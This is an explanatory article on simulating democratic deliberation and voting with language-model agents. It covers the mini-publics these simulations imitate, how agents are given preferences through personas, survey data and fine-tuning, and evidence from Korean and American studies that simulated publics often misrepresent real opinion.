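# Simulating democratic deliberation and voting with language-model agents

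## What a simulated deliberation is and what it can be tested against

A simulated deliberation is a computer experiment in which language models play members of the public, discuss a political question and vote on it. Researchers run these experiments to study how groups reason, to compare ways of counting votes, and to estimate what a real public would conclude if it had the time and information to think a question through. The last purpose is by far the most demanding, because it requires the simulated public to resemble a real one, and a simulation can run correctly without doing so.

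### Talking and voting

Political theorists distinguish two ways for a group to reach a decision. Aggregation merges many people's votes or preferences into a single result. Deliberation, as List (2017) describes it in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, is a procedure meant to promote "substantive, balanced, and civil discussion", in which participants keep to the options and the reasons for and against them, hear different perspectives, and treat one another with respect.

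A vote can settle a matter among people who will never agree, but it takes their preferences as they are, however hasty or ill-informed. Discussion can inform people and change their minds, though it may well leave them divided. List points out that very few organisations manage to decide everything by consensus, with the Quakers as the usual exception. Groups therefore commonly talk first and vote afterwards, and most simulations copy this arrangement.

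Deliberation can also make voting work better. With three options, one majority may prefer x to y, another y to z, and a third z to x, so that every option loses to another. List, Luskin and colleagues, in *Deliberation, single-peakedness, and the possibility of meaningful democracy*, compared people's preferences before and after real discussions and found that they moved towards single-peakedness, a pattern that prevents such cycles. Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie along one line, say from least to most expensive, and each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite. People can agree on this order and still have different favourites.

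### Mini-publics and what they cost

A whole country cannot easily discuss a bill together, so governments convene mini-publics, which are small groups of citizens, usually drawn by lot, who discuss a public question on behalf of the rest. In *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, an OECD study of 289 cases, Česnulaitytė counts only mini-publics that a public authority commissioned, that selected participants at random while aiming for demographic balance, and that included at least a day of face-to-face discussion. The most elaborate kind, the citizens' assembly, has on average 90 members who meet for almost 19 days and then vote on recommendations. A citizens' jury has about 34 members and lasts about four days.

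A deliberative poll measures opinion and makes no recommendations. James Fishkin devised it in 1988, and Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes the steps. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, send participants balanced briefing materials, and bring them together for a weekend of moderated small-group discussion and questions to experts and politicians. Then they repeat the original survey. In a 2011 poll in South Korea, the share of participants who thought the country should possess nuclear weapons fell from 53% to 34%. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* argues that, because the sample is random, the second set of answers should show what the whole population would think if it could deliberate under similarly good conditions. The more ambitious simulations try to predict this post-deliberation opinion.

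Real deliberation is expensive. Česnulaitytė puts the average cost of a citizens' assembly at about €1.8 million and of a citizens' jury at about €67,000, but gives no figure for deliberative polls. Ireland's first assembly under its current system cost more than €2 million over two years, according to government data in Echo Live's *Citizens' assemblies cost taxpayers over €6.8 million, new figures reveal*. No one can rerun the same assembly with a different briefing or different people at each table to see how much either affected the outcome.

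One way to save money on deliberation is to automate the moderator while keeping human participants. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* reports a deliberative poll in which 962 Americans discussed climate policy by video in 104 small groups, with software managing the speaking queue and the agenda. Their views shifted significantly on 66 of 72 propositions. Simulation replaces the participants too. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min et al., 2026) describes the attraction as an efficient preview in which policymakers could see, before convening anyone, which arguments come up, which groups might side together and where disagreement persists.

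### From formulas to agents that talk

Simulated voters are older than language models, but they did not talk. Soutif, Adam and Bouveret (2021), in *Multi-agent simulation of voter's behaviour*, represented each voter as a point in an eleven-dimensional space, one dimension for the voter's mark for each candidate in the 2017 French presidential election. After every opinion poll a formula moved the points, and each voter then chose the nearest candidate. Under one formula voters moved towards whichever of the poll's top three they liked best, and a poll that put a fringe candidate ahead of Emmanuel Macron was enough to change the winner. Mehra, Sreenivas and Larson (2023), in *Deliberation and Voting in Approval-Based Multi-Winner Elections*, did model discussion, but as arithmetic. A speaker announces how much they value each candidate, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a listener whose own value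 lies close enough moves part of the way:

new value = (1 − w) × own value + w × speaker's value

Here w is the weight the listener gives the speaker. With a weight of 0.5, a listener at 0.4 who hears a speaker at 0.6 moves to 0.5. If the gap between them exceeds the listener's tolerance, the listener doesn't move. In almost all the set-ups tested, this process raised voters' satisfaction with the winning committee and the number of voters who approved of at least one winner. The gains were largest when groups mixed majority and minority voters.

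Voters in these models are never given reasons for a view. Oswald (2025), in *Artificial Utopia*, sees language as one of the fundamental elements of social life that such models leave out, and thinks language models could restore it by letting simulated citizens speak to one another. Oswald also doubts whether a model trained on the texts of particular contemporary cultures can represent the change in values that a citizens' assembly might bring about. Mehra and colleagues can always explain why a simulated voter changed position, because they wrote the rule of persuasion themselves. Nobody has written such a rule for a language model, so researchers have to find out by experiment what makes its answers change.

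An agent here is a language model prompted or trained to act as one participant, with its own instructions and memory of the discussion. Its persona describes the person it has to play, including age, occupation, values and perhaps answers to an earlier survey. *Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2025) presents a software toolkit that creates personas from respondents to the American National Election Studies, a survey of US citizens, by turning their demographics and political positions into instructions for the model. The user decides which agents see which others' remarks, and may add a moderator, another model that summarises the exchange. Ashkinaze and colleagues state that the system is inspired by human deliberation but is not meant to replace it.

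A preference profile lists each participant's preferences over the options. A ballot is what a voter submits, which may be a single choice, a set of approvals, a ranking or a distribution of points. A voting rule is the procedure that turns the ballots into a winner, a set of winners or a ranking.

### Six agents and a high street

Suppose a town is deciding whether to leave its high street open to cars, close it to them at weekends, or close it to them permanently. Researchers write six personas, give each one to an agent, and ask each agent to rank the three options in private. Those six rankings are the first preference profile.

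The discussion can follow the protocol of Jang and colleagues, who seat six agents together for three rounds. In each round every agent reads the whole transcript so far, speaks once, and adds its contribution to the transcript. The researchers then repeat the private survey. They keep the survey answers out of the transcript, so an agent can learn another's position only from what that agent says aloud. Here is an invented result, with each agent's options in order of preference:

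| Agent's persona | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Retired shopkeeper | open, weekends, closed | open, weekends, closed |
| Nurse who drives to work | open, weekends, closed | open, weekends, closed |
| Delivery driver | open, weekends, closed | weekends, open, closed |
| Café owner | weekends, closed, open | weekends, closed, open |
| Parent of small children | closed, weekends, open | weekends, closed, open |
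| Student who cycles | closed, weekends, open | closed, weekends, open |

Someone who sees only the final winner cannot know whether the discussion or the form of the ballot produced it. If each ballot names one option, the open street wins the first survey with three votes, against two for permanent closure and one for weekend closure. After the discussion, weekend closure wins with three votes, which looks like a compromise the agents reached through argument. But if the researchers had asked each agent to approve its top two options, weekend closure would have won the first survey, before any discussion, with six approvals against three for each of the other options.

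### Three links that can fail

The simulated result is connected to the real town by a chain, and the chain can break in different places.

The first step is from the population to the agents' preferences. The real town's delivery drivers may be split on whether the street should be open, while the model produces a driver who wants it open because its training texts suggest a driver would. Jang and colleagues call the requirement at this step opinion representation, which means that the agents' opinions should have the same distribution across demographic groups as the population's. Researchers can test this by comparing the agents' opinions with a survey of real people. They have to compare each group separately, because errors about the old and the young can cancel out in the total.

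The discussion takes place between those preferences and the ballots. During it, an agent may stop following its persona, or drift towards an answer that the underlying model tends to give whatever the persona. It may also give way to a majority, which *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) calls debate capture. *AGORA* (2026), a simulation of public participation in transport planning, accordingly treats discussion as "an active source of outcome variation" and not just a way for agents to express views they already hold.

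This link is hard to test because deliberation is supposed to change minds, so the delivery driver's new ranking is not a fault in itself. It would be a success if another agent had pointed out that vans could still unload before ten, which a driver might reasonably care about, but a fault if the driver had switched for no reason that anyone in the room gave. A control condition called the sealed monologue helps to separate these cases by putting the same agent through the same rounds without showing it what the others say. If the driver still switches, the others' arguments probably did not cause the change.

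The last step, from ballots to outcome, is the easiest to check. An ordinary program can count the ballots, and anyone can verify the count by hand against the definition of the voting rule. The choice of rule is more of a problem, since the same opinions produced two different winners on the first survey above, and List notes that no single rule is best for every purpose. If a language model summarizes "the view of the group" instead of counting ballots, people can no longer check even the arithmetic.

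Two measures cover the steps before the count. Population fidelity is how closely the agents' opinions match those of the people they are meant to represent. Preference fidelity is how closely an agent's arguments and ballots follow the preferences that the researchers gave it. If 60 of every 100 residents want the street open, a simulation with 100 agents can pass on one measure and fail on the other:

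- Sixty agents start out wanting the street open, but half of these vote to close it although nobody gave them a reason: good population fidelity, poor preference fidelity.
- Ninety agents start out wanting the street open, and every agent argues and votes accordingly: poor population fidelity, perfect preference fidelity.

A simulation's requirements depend on its purpose. Comparing how two voting rules treat a minority requires only preference fidelity, so the minority can be invented. Forecasting the town's decision also requires agents that match the town's actual residents and change their minds roughly as those residents would. Only a record of real people's views before and after deliberation can test whether the agents change their minds realistically, so Jang and colleagues also recreated South Korea's 2017 Shin-Kori deliberative poll with agents.

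*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) rejects grading simulated deliberation by its fidelity to the real kind. It argues that the two differ "not in fidelity but in kind", because language models neither start with nor develop the variety of perspectives that makes deliberation worth having. This objection may be right about forecasting. It is weaker against experiments in which researchers supply the variety themselves, provided that the variety survives the discussion, and they can measure whether it does.

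### Why agreement is not a score

Researchers have often had language models debate problems that have a checkable answer. On such problems, agreement can be evidence of correctness, for a reason given by Condorcet's jury theorem. As List explains it, the theorem holds that if voters judge independently and each is more likely than chance to be right, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and the probability approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. The theorem requires a fact for the voters to be right about, such as whether a defendant committed the crime. It also requires independence, and six agents that run on the same model are unlikely to judge independently.

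Whether to close a high street depends partly on facts, such as what happens to the shops' takings, but also on how much weight to give to trade, quiet, safety and convenience. There is no correct weighting to check against, so the decision can't be scored for accuracy. *Preserving Disagreement* argues against scoring agreement instead. It warns of artificial consensus, which is agreement that comes from the shared model or the set-up rather than from the views the agents were assigned, and in policy deliberation it counts convergence as "a failure mode, not a success criterion".

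That rule suits a simulation meant to map where different values lead, but it is too strong as a general rule. Real groups sometimes agree, and if the town's residents would have settled on weekend closure, a faithful simulation should too. An agreement should be judged by how it came about and what was lost in reaching it. Agents can converge while losing particular facts and minority considerations, so *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) tracks both through the discussion and checks whether they remain at the end. *KITA AI* (2026) reports a failure to converge as a finding and sets out the likely consequences of each position under several systems of value.

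If six agents vote unanimously for weekend closure, they may have been persuaded by a good argument, or they may agree because they all run on the same model. One way to find out is to run each perspective on a different model. *Preserving Disagreement* tried this in two scenarios, and artificial consensus fell substantially in both.

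## How agents are given preferences

Researchers can tell the retired shopkeeper's agent to favour an open high street, or they can supply facts from which the model can infer that preference. The methods differ mainly in how much the model must infer, from almost everything when it is given only an age and an occupation to nothing when it is given a written ranking of the options.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026) distinguishes three types of persona. A demographic persona describes a typical member of some group, a character persona imitates a known or fictional figure, and an individualised persona represents one real person. Simulated electorates mostly use demographic and individualised personas, though some experiments give the agent only a value or a ranking.

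### Drawing a voter from a survey or census

Plurals, a toolkit by Ashkinaze and colleagues, builds its demographic personas from a 2024 pilot survey by the American National Election Studies. If a researcher wants a very conservative agent, the program randomly picks one of the respondents who described themselves that way. It uses the survey's weights, so a respondent who represents twice as many Americans is twice as likely to be picked. It then fills in stock sentences with that respondent's age, education, gender, race, party, ideology, children at home, employment, region, type of area and state.

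In an example from the software's documentation page, Plurals' *Agents*, the draw produced a retired 68-year-old white Republican woman with a high-school diploma, living in suburban Virginia. The program inserted her details into a template of general instructions for playing any persona. The agent had to think, talk and write like her, use plain language, avoid mentioning her party or demographics, and not be "overly polite or politically correct". When asked whether the United States should ban assault rifles, it said no and called for better enforcement and mental health care instead.

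The persona describes a real respondent but doesn't mention guns, so the model had to infer what a very conservative retired woman from Virginia would probably think about rifles. A thousand personas drawn at random would roughly match the American mix of ages, parties and states, but the agents could still misrepresent American opinion.

Extra attributes make the agents sound less alike. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked two models for positions on four political issues, sometimes as just "a liberal" or "a conservative" and sometimes with a full persona. The full personas produced more varied wording in 76 of 80 comparisons with GPT-4o and in all 80 with Claude Sonnet. They call this result almost true by definition, and it concerns only vocabulary, so the agents could still be expressing the same opinion in different words.

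A census covers far more people than a survey but records no politics, so researchers have to add the politics afterwards. Kang (2026), in *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation*, built South Korean electorates of 5,000 agents in stages:

- Kang drew each agent's age, sex, province, education and marital status together from 794,342 census records, so that each combination turned up about as often as it does in the population.
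- Rules and probability tables added an occupation, income, housing type, religion and main news source.
- A separate social survey supplied the political orientation. If 40% of respondents of the same age, sex, region and education were conservative, the agent had a 40% chance of being conservative.
- The program drew five belief scores between 0 and 1. Economic views, for instance, centred on 0.72 for progressives, 0.50 for moderates and 0.28 for conservatives.

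Each stage adds an assumption, some of them large. About a third of the electorate was moderate in the social survey, compared with 48% in Gallup Korea's figures. The Gallup share is higher because Gallup accepts "don't know" as an answer and Kang counted those people as moderates. Kang moved agents between camps to match Gallup. Which figure is right depends on how one defines a moderate, which can't be settled with census data.

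### Using a person's own answers

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines a digital twin as an agent that is built from one person's real responses and is meant to answer new questions as that person would. Twin-2K-500, a dataset made for this purpose, contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to 500 questions, including personality tests, reasoning problems and economic choices. Researchers who use it hold back 88 of the questions to test the twins.

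In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of organising information about members of a Dutch survey panel in a prompt. The simplest prompt held 34 background facts and no earlier answers. The second added a summary of the person's earlier answers, written by GPT-5.4. The other two added the summary and a selection of the original answers, chosen afresh for each batch of new questions. One used the answers that shared the most words with the new questions, and the other used those closest to them in meaning. For a question about closing a high street, a search by words might find an old answer about street lighting, and a search by meaning might find one about car-free Sundays.

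*Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) instead sorts survey answers by whether they describe who the person is, how they make choices, or what they want.

Giving the model information about people improved its accuracy modestly. On one set of questions, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of people's answers with no information about the respondents, 50.7% with the background facts and 53.1% with answers selected by meaning.

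### Stating the preference outright

Researchers who want to study a voting rule can give agents their preferences directly. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) gives its agent a complete ranking of the options and defines the sincere ballot for each voting rule in advance. Under approval voting, the sincere ballot approves the top half of the options, rounded up, so an agent choosing among three should approve two. If it ranks the high-street options as open, weekends, closed, it should approve the first two. Researchers can then easily measure preference fidelity by counting any other ballot as a departure.

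A stated value, such as "quiet matters more than trade", is less exact because the agent has to apply it to the options. *The Deliberative Deficit* bases its personas on clusters of real answers. To check the wording, a model reads the finished description and picks, from a fixed list, the five considerations that this person would care about most. If it picks the wrong ones, the description does not convey the intended priorities.

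Even clearly stated preferences may not determine how a persona would vote. Someone who values quiet over trade presumably prefers closing a street permanently to leaving it open, but might rank weekend closure first, second or last. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that frontier models systematically fail to distinguish cases in which the stated preferences determine a choice from cases in which they don't. A voting agent with this fault makes up the missing preference, and its ballot looks the same as one that the persona implies.

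The instruction given with a persona can also change an agent's vote. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) gave models a written biography and asked them to vote yes or no on a policy, once as a delegate who follows the person's wishes and once as a trustee who serves the person's long-term interests. In some cases the two votes differed.

### Representatives that leave the decision unchanged

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, judge an agent by what happens to the group when it takes a person's place. Their definition needs four pieces of notation:

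- π* is the behaviour of the real participants: for every situation x, the probability of each thing u they might say or do.
- π̃ is the behaviour of the same group after agents have replaced one or more people.
- τ is the mechanism, the procedure that turns contributions into an outcome ω. It may be a vote count or a mediator who drafts a joint statement.
- Q(ω) lists how good the outcome is for each participant.

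The agents are good representatives if

E[Q(ω)] under π* and τ = E[Q(ω)] under π̃ and τ

for every mechanism τ and every payoff function Q in a chosen set. E stands for the expected value, roughly the average over many repetitions, because neither people nor models always respond in the same way. Jarrett and colleagues score a group of agents by the largest gap between the two sides, so a perfect score is zero.

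A "digital clone", an agent that predicts every individual answer, has to meet a stricter condition:

π̃(u | x) = π*(u | x) for every situation x and every contribution u

If this holds, the mechanism receives the same contributions with the same probabilities, so the outcomes must match. Outcomes can also match when it doesn't hold, because a mechanism may ignore part of what people say. In the second high-street survey, weekend closure won with three first choices, one of them from the delivery driver, who ranked the options weekends, open, closed. An agent that voted weekends, closed, open in the driver's place would fail as a clone because it swapped the last two options, but the count of first choices would stay the same.

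This tolerance makes sense for tone or spelling, but it can also hide a serious failure. Suppose an agent replaces the student, the only participant whose first choice is permanent closure, and votes for weekend closure. Weekend closure now wins with four votes instead of three, and the agent passes because the decision is unchanged. Losing this minority view counts as an error only if the chosen set includes a mechanism under which the student's vote can affect the result. If the town drew one of the six ballots at random, for example, permanent closure would have a one-in-six chance with the real student and none with the agent.

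Agents that predict most individual answers correctly can still produce the wrong group outcome. Jarrett and colleagues point out that small errors can compound over several turns of interaction, and a single wrong vote can decide a close contest.

Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on records of real discussions in Britain. In groups of three to five, participants each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted a consensus statement, the participants criticised it, and the model revised it. The agents replaced the participants only in the criticism step. The researchers fine-tuned models (continued their training) on the critiques of 1,828 participants, rather than training a separate model for each person, and then tested them on 462 other people. For each new person, the fine-tuned model received the question, the draft and the opinion that the person had already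 written.

In one case, the draft concerned a wealth tax. The real participant accepted a tax but worried that a severe one would drive the wealthy abroad. The larger fine-tuned model's response also agreed with the draft and included a warning that people would leave if the tax were too severe. The same model's response without fine-tuning expressed doubt that there should be a tax at all.

When models without fine-tuning replaced one participant or the whole group, the revised statements became significantly worse for the people being replaced. With fine-tuned models, they became little or no worse. But another model estimated how much people would like each statement, and Jarrett and colleagues want human judgements to confirm those estimates.

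In a second test, a language model compared the new statements with the original ones. Replacing a single person with an agent made roughly the same small difference, whichever agent was used. Jarrett and colleagues think this is because the mediator tends to disregard outlying critiques. If so, an agent replacing someone with outlying views could have passed this test with almost any critique.

### Predicting the choices people did not make

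Augmented democracy is César Hidalgo's proposal that each citizen should have a software agent to help them express preferences on individual policies, since few people have time to study hundreds of policies. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested whether a model could predict such preferences. Their data came from Brazucracia, a website that ran during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. It showed volunteers pairs of proposals from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro and asked which they preferred. The dataset has 267 participants, 67 proposals and 8,719 choices, or about 33 choices per person out of 2,211 possible pairs.

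Each training example described a participant, such as a 26-year-old liberal man with a master's degree living in Rio de Janeiro, and gave the two proposals and the participant's choice. The researchers also included each example with the proposals in reverse order, because the order can affect a model's answer. They fine-tuned six models on data from half of the participants, then had the models predict the other half's choices from demographics and political orientation.

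They compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing participants always pick Lula's proposals and conservatives always pick Bolsonaro's. The models beat the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. On left-wing participants' choices involving Lula's proposals, every model was right at least 80% of the time, against 71% for the rule. The rule can't predict choices between two proposals from the same candidate's programme, which the models predicted correctly 65% to 77% of the time. Overall, LLaMA-2 7B did best with 76.7%, ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo with 70.4%. All six models are now old, so the figures are best read as showing what was possible in 2024.

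A model could beat the bundle rule by learning which proposals nearly everyone likes, without knowing much about the individual. The results for the whole group are consistent with this, because they depended little on which demographic facts the researchers included.

To measure opinion in the whole group, Gudiño and colleagues gave each proposal a win rate:

win rate = times people chose the proposal ÷ times it appeared in a pair

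They then checked how well a small sample of participants could reproduce the win rates of all 267. They used R², which measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, with 100% being a perfect match. With 5% of the participants, about 13 people, R² was around 30%. It rose to about 75% when a model trained on those 13 people predicted the choices of about 50 others. With a quarter of the participants in the sample, predictions added only 7 to 10 points to R², so the method helped most when there was little real data.

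Those predictions were about new people. The researchers also had GPT-3.5 Turbo predict further choices, including choices on new proposals, by people whose earlier choices it had been given. This is closer to what a citizen's own agent would do. The improvement was larger still, and the researchers suggest this is probably because a person's past choices are more informative than their demographics. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) has since extended the approach from citizens to political parties.

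### Data, privacy and stereotypes

| Method | Data about real people | What the model has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic profile | Attributes from a census or survey | The whole opinion |
| Recorded answers | Up to hundreds of answers from each person | The answer to the new question |
| Stated value | None needed | How the value applies to the options |
| Stated ranking | None needed | Nothing at the start |
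| Fine-tuning | Thousands of past choices or comments | How patterns from the training data apply to a new person or proposal |

Better data about people's preferences is expensive to collect. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that agents built from these interviews reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later, compared with about 70% for agents given only demographic data. The extra 15 points may be worth the expense for a national forecast, but a town council would be unlikely to pay for the interviews.

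Giving an agent more data about a real person intrudes more on that person's privacy. Jia and colleagues identify respondents only by number, but 34 background facts and years of answers may still be enough to identify someone, and the prompts go to commercial models. *Synthetic Personalities* discusses building digital twins from records that companies already hold, including those from loyalty programmes, whose members presumably did not expect their data to be used to simulate their political views. Fine-tuning adds to the problem because someone's data is much harder to remove from a trained model than from a prompt. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a simulator that uses no interviews or individual training records and runs on a laptop. It avoids most of these problems but does not represent anyone in particular.

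The less researchers know about each person, the more they rely on labels such as "conservative", and labels bring stereotypes with them. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a solar-panel company that would appeal to conservatives, it tended to offer political clichés, such as a founder who was a veteran. They also asked ten agents with full conservative personas what they would personally want, and these agents mostly gave practical details. Real conservatives preferred the companies based on the agents' answers in 88% of trials, although using ten agents instead of one may partly explain this result.

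In Kang's simulated electorate, labelling agents "moderate" pushed their votes toward progressive candidates. Under a plain prompt, 97% of the agents with this label voted progressive, which would make a conservative victory practically impossible in a country where conservatives do win. The label was only part of the cause, since the figure was already 82% when the prompt contained only demographics. Kang reduced it to 59% by spelling out the parties' positions, telling the model to reason as the voter and not as an AI, and describing moderates as equally likely to vote for either camp. The last change is a doubtful remedy because it tells the model how moderates vote, which is a large part of what an election simulation should find out.

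Training on real choices does not remove the problem either. All six of Gudiño and colleagues' models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives or centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without, even after the researchers balanced the groups in the training data.

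## Whether the agents' opinions match those of real people

In the first well-known test of synthetic respondents, *Out of One, Many*, Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave a language model short descriptions of thousands of respondents to the American National Election Studies and had it predict how each person had voted. A summary in Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* puts the model's accuracy at 90%. The method became known as silicon sampling, and by October 2026 several startups and hundreds of research papers were devoted to it, according to Recht (2026) in *Frontiers in Making up People*.

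American votes are easy to predict, because anyone who knows a person's party can usually guess the vote. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) later found, according to Verasight's summary, that the method worked much better for majority groups, especially white people, than for others. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, found that a model's answers varied far less than those of real respondents. Minor changes to the prompt's wording altered the results, and the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months.

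### Four errors and what they do to a vote

A simulated public can misrepresent a real one in several ways, and they do different amounts of damage:

- Wrong average: too many or too few agents hold a view.
- Too little variation: agents with similar personas all give the same answer, although real people of that kind disagree with one another.
- Exaggerated group differences: the agents have the right group ahead, but by too much.
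- Wrong direction: the agents have the wrong group ahead.

Suppose that a town of 100 voters, 40 of them older and 60 younger, has to choose between an open and a closed high street. In reality 70% of the older voters and 40% of the younger ones want it open. In this invented example, each row after the first contains one error:

| Simulated town | Older voters for "open" (of 40) | Younger voters for "open" (of 60) | Total |
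|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 28 | 24 | 52 |
| Wrong average: both groups 5 points too low | 26 | 21 | 47 |
| Too little variation: everyone votes with their group's majority | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Exaggerated difference: 55 points instead of 30 | 34 | 18 | 52 |
| Wrong direction: younger voters keener than older ones | 16 | 36 | 52 |

A wrong average changes the result directly. Too little variation can do so too, because when there are only two options, a group can become more uniform only if its support for one of them moves towards 0 or 100 percent. Here the younger group's modest majority for closing the street becomes unanimous and outweighs everyone else.

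The other two errors don't change this count because the mistakes about the two groups cancel out, but they no longer do so if one group casts fewer votes than expected. If half of the younger voters stay at home, the real town still keeps its street open, by 40 votes to 30, but the simulated town with the wrong direction closes it, by 36 to 34.

### Eight policy questions in South Korea

Jang and colleagues tested for nearly all of these errors at once, before their agents discussed anything. They took 640 personas from the public collection Nemotron-Personas-Korea, four for every combination of sex, age band, level of education and region. Each persona consisted of these facts and a written life story. The eight questions came from two national surveys, one of 3,008 people about the environment and one of 2,800 people about the low birth rate. Where a question had more than two answers,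 the researchers kept two contrasting ones. Each agent chose between the two answers in private, with the answers in random order and no neutral option.

They also repeated the survey with less and less information in the prompt. First they removed the life story, then the demographic facts, leaving only an instruction to be a South Korean citizen, and finally the citizen as well. These are the results for their main model, GPT-6-sol, as the percentage that preferred the policy named first:

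| Policy choice | Real survey | Full persona | Demographics only | "Korean citizen" | No persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment over economic growth | 68 | 90 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Stronger penalties over voluntary efforts | 54 | 43 | 38 | 16 | 18 |
| Adapting to climate change over energy transition | 70 | 97 | 89 | 19 | 1 |
| Renewable technology over recycling technology | 51 | 12 | 76 | 100 | 100 |
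| Flexible work over higher parental-leave pay | 61 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| More childcare over better school curricula | 58 | 79 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Tax benefits over cash support | 56 | 11 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Easier home loans over reserved housing | 53 | 98 | 97 | 50 | 49 |
| Average gap from the survey, in points | – | 31 | 30 | 39 | 41 |

With full personas, the agents' answers differed from the survey results by an average of 31 points per question. On three of the eight questions, the agents' majority opposed the survey's. One of these reversals, on renewable technology, means little because real people were almost evenly divided. The reversal on tax benefits matters more, since 56% of people preferred them but only 11% of the agents did.

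Giving the agents four demographic facts reduced the average gap from 39 points to 30. Adding a life story did not reduce it further, though it changed individual answers a great deal. Support for renewable technology fell from 76% to 12% when the stories were added, moving the agents from 25 points above the survey to 39 points below it. A vivid biography may make an agent more convincing to read without making it more representative. On housing, the model came closest to the public when it was told only that it was a Korean citizen, though its 50% result may only mean that it had no settled answer.

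The agents did no better than chance at reproducing the direction of differences between groups. Jang and colleagues compared pairs of groups, such as men and women, on each question and checked whether the same group was ahead among the agents as among real people. The agents had the right group ahead in 49 of 110 comparisons and the wrong one in 51, and the other 10 were ties. Small differences in a survey can be noise, but the agents did no better on the 39 comparisons in which the real groups were more than 5 points apart, with 14 right and 19 reversed.

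On the question about the environment and growth, for example, 87% of Koreans with no more than a middle-school education put the environment first, compared with 68% of those with graduate degrees. The agents' figures were 86% and 98%. The agents closely matched the least educated group but reversed the relationship between education and environmentalism, perhaps because the model's training texts associate green opinions with educated people.

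To measure variation, the researchers gave the agents the original questionnaires, which asked people to name their first and second choices from a longer list. On three environmental questions, two real respondents of the same sex, age band, education and region named the same pair of options 4% to 8% of the time. Two agents matched the same way did so 46% to 47% of the time, and with GPT-4.1-mini the figure reached 93% on one question. Adding a second agent from the same demographic group therefore provides much less new information than interviewing a second person.

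The longer lists also showed that the agents favoured some policies far more than people did, which the two-way choice had hidden. When the housing question listed all its options, 98.8% of the agents put dedicated housing supply among their top two, compared with 33.7% of people. Fewer than 3% of the agents chose either of the two policies offered in the shorter version. The agents' support for renewable technology was 12% in the two-way choice and 94% under the original questionnaire and scoring. Among people, it was 51%.

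Other changes to the set-up helped little. Models normally choose among likely answers with some randomness, but Jang and colleagues had turned this off, so the model always gave its most likely answer. That seemed a likely cause of the lack of variety, but restoring the randomness left the average gap at 31 points. The pool also had equal numbers from every demographic cell, unlike South Korea itself. Reweighting it to match the environmental survey's respondents reduced the average gap for groups on those questions only from 25.0 to 24.2 points. An English version with 256 American personas differed from Pew Research Center's survey results by 33 points.

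All six models failed, with average gaps of 23 to 31 points, and none had the right group ahead in more than 51 of the 110 comparisons. Their results also differed enough that a researcher's findings could depend on the choice of model. When simulating the same 640 Koreans on the housing question, 100% of GPT-6-luna's agents preferred easier loans, but only 16% of Qwen-3.8-flash's did.

Most of these models were small and cheap, and the researchers turned off their step-by-step reasoning. A stronger model that reasons before answering might do better, but the comparison gives little reason to expect it. GPT-6-sol was no closer to the public than the much older GPT-4.1-mini, with gaps of 31 and 30 points respectively.

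### Synthetic surveys of Americans

Pew Research Center compared digital twins with high-quality opinion polls in the United States. *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the twins estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. One chapter, *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* (2026), adds that they tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. Pew has a stake in the result because its business is conducting surveys, and Deane (2026) states in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that it does not use AI to create or model public opinion. But its findings on near-universal answers agree with the Korean findings of Jang and colleagues, who do not sell surveys.

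Verasight sells surveys of real people, so its commercial interest is even plainer. Its reports are still useful because they give figures for several methods. An early one, Morris's *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, found average errors of 4 to 23 points, depending on the model. The excerpt in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) reports errors that averaged about 8 points for the main demographic groups, but reached 15 points for Black respondents on disapproval of Donald Trump and 30 points for one smaller group. About 3% of people answered "don't know", but the best model almost never did.

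That missing 3% is a small example of too little variation, and uncommon answers seem particularly likely to be underrepresented. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* reports options that more than 5% of people chose but the model chose less than 1% of the time. This hardly matters in a vote between two popular options, but 5% of a citizens' assembly would be four or five members, enough to raise an argument that nobody else had thought of.

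More agents do not solve the problem. A poll of real people improves with size because part of its error comes from the luck of the draw. If a share p of the population holds a view, the standard error of a random sample of n people is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For an evenly divided population, a random sample has a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 points with 500 people and 1.4 points with 5,000. When Morris, Leff and Enns increased a simulated sample from 500 to 5,000 agents in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the error went from 6.8 points to 6.7. The error came from the model, so every additional agent had the same error. A margin of error of 1.4 points for a simulated poll therefore describes only how precisely the poll measures the model's answers.

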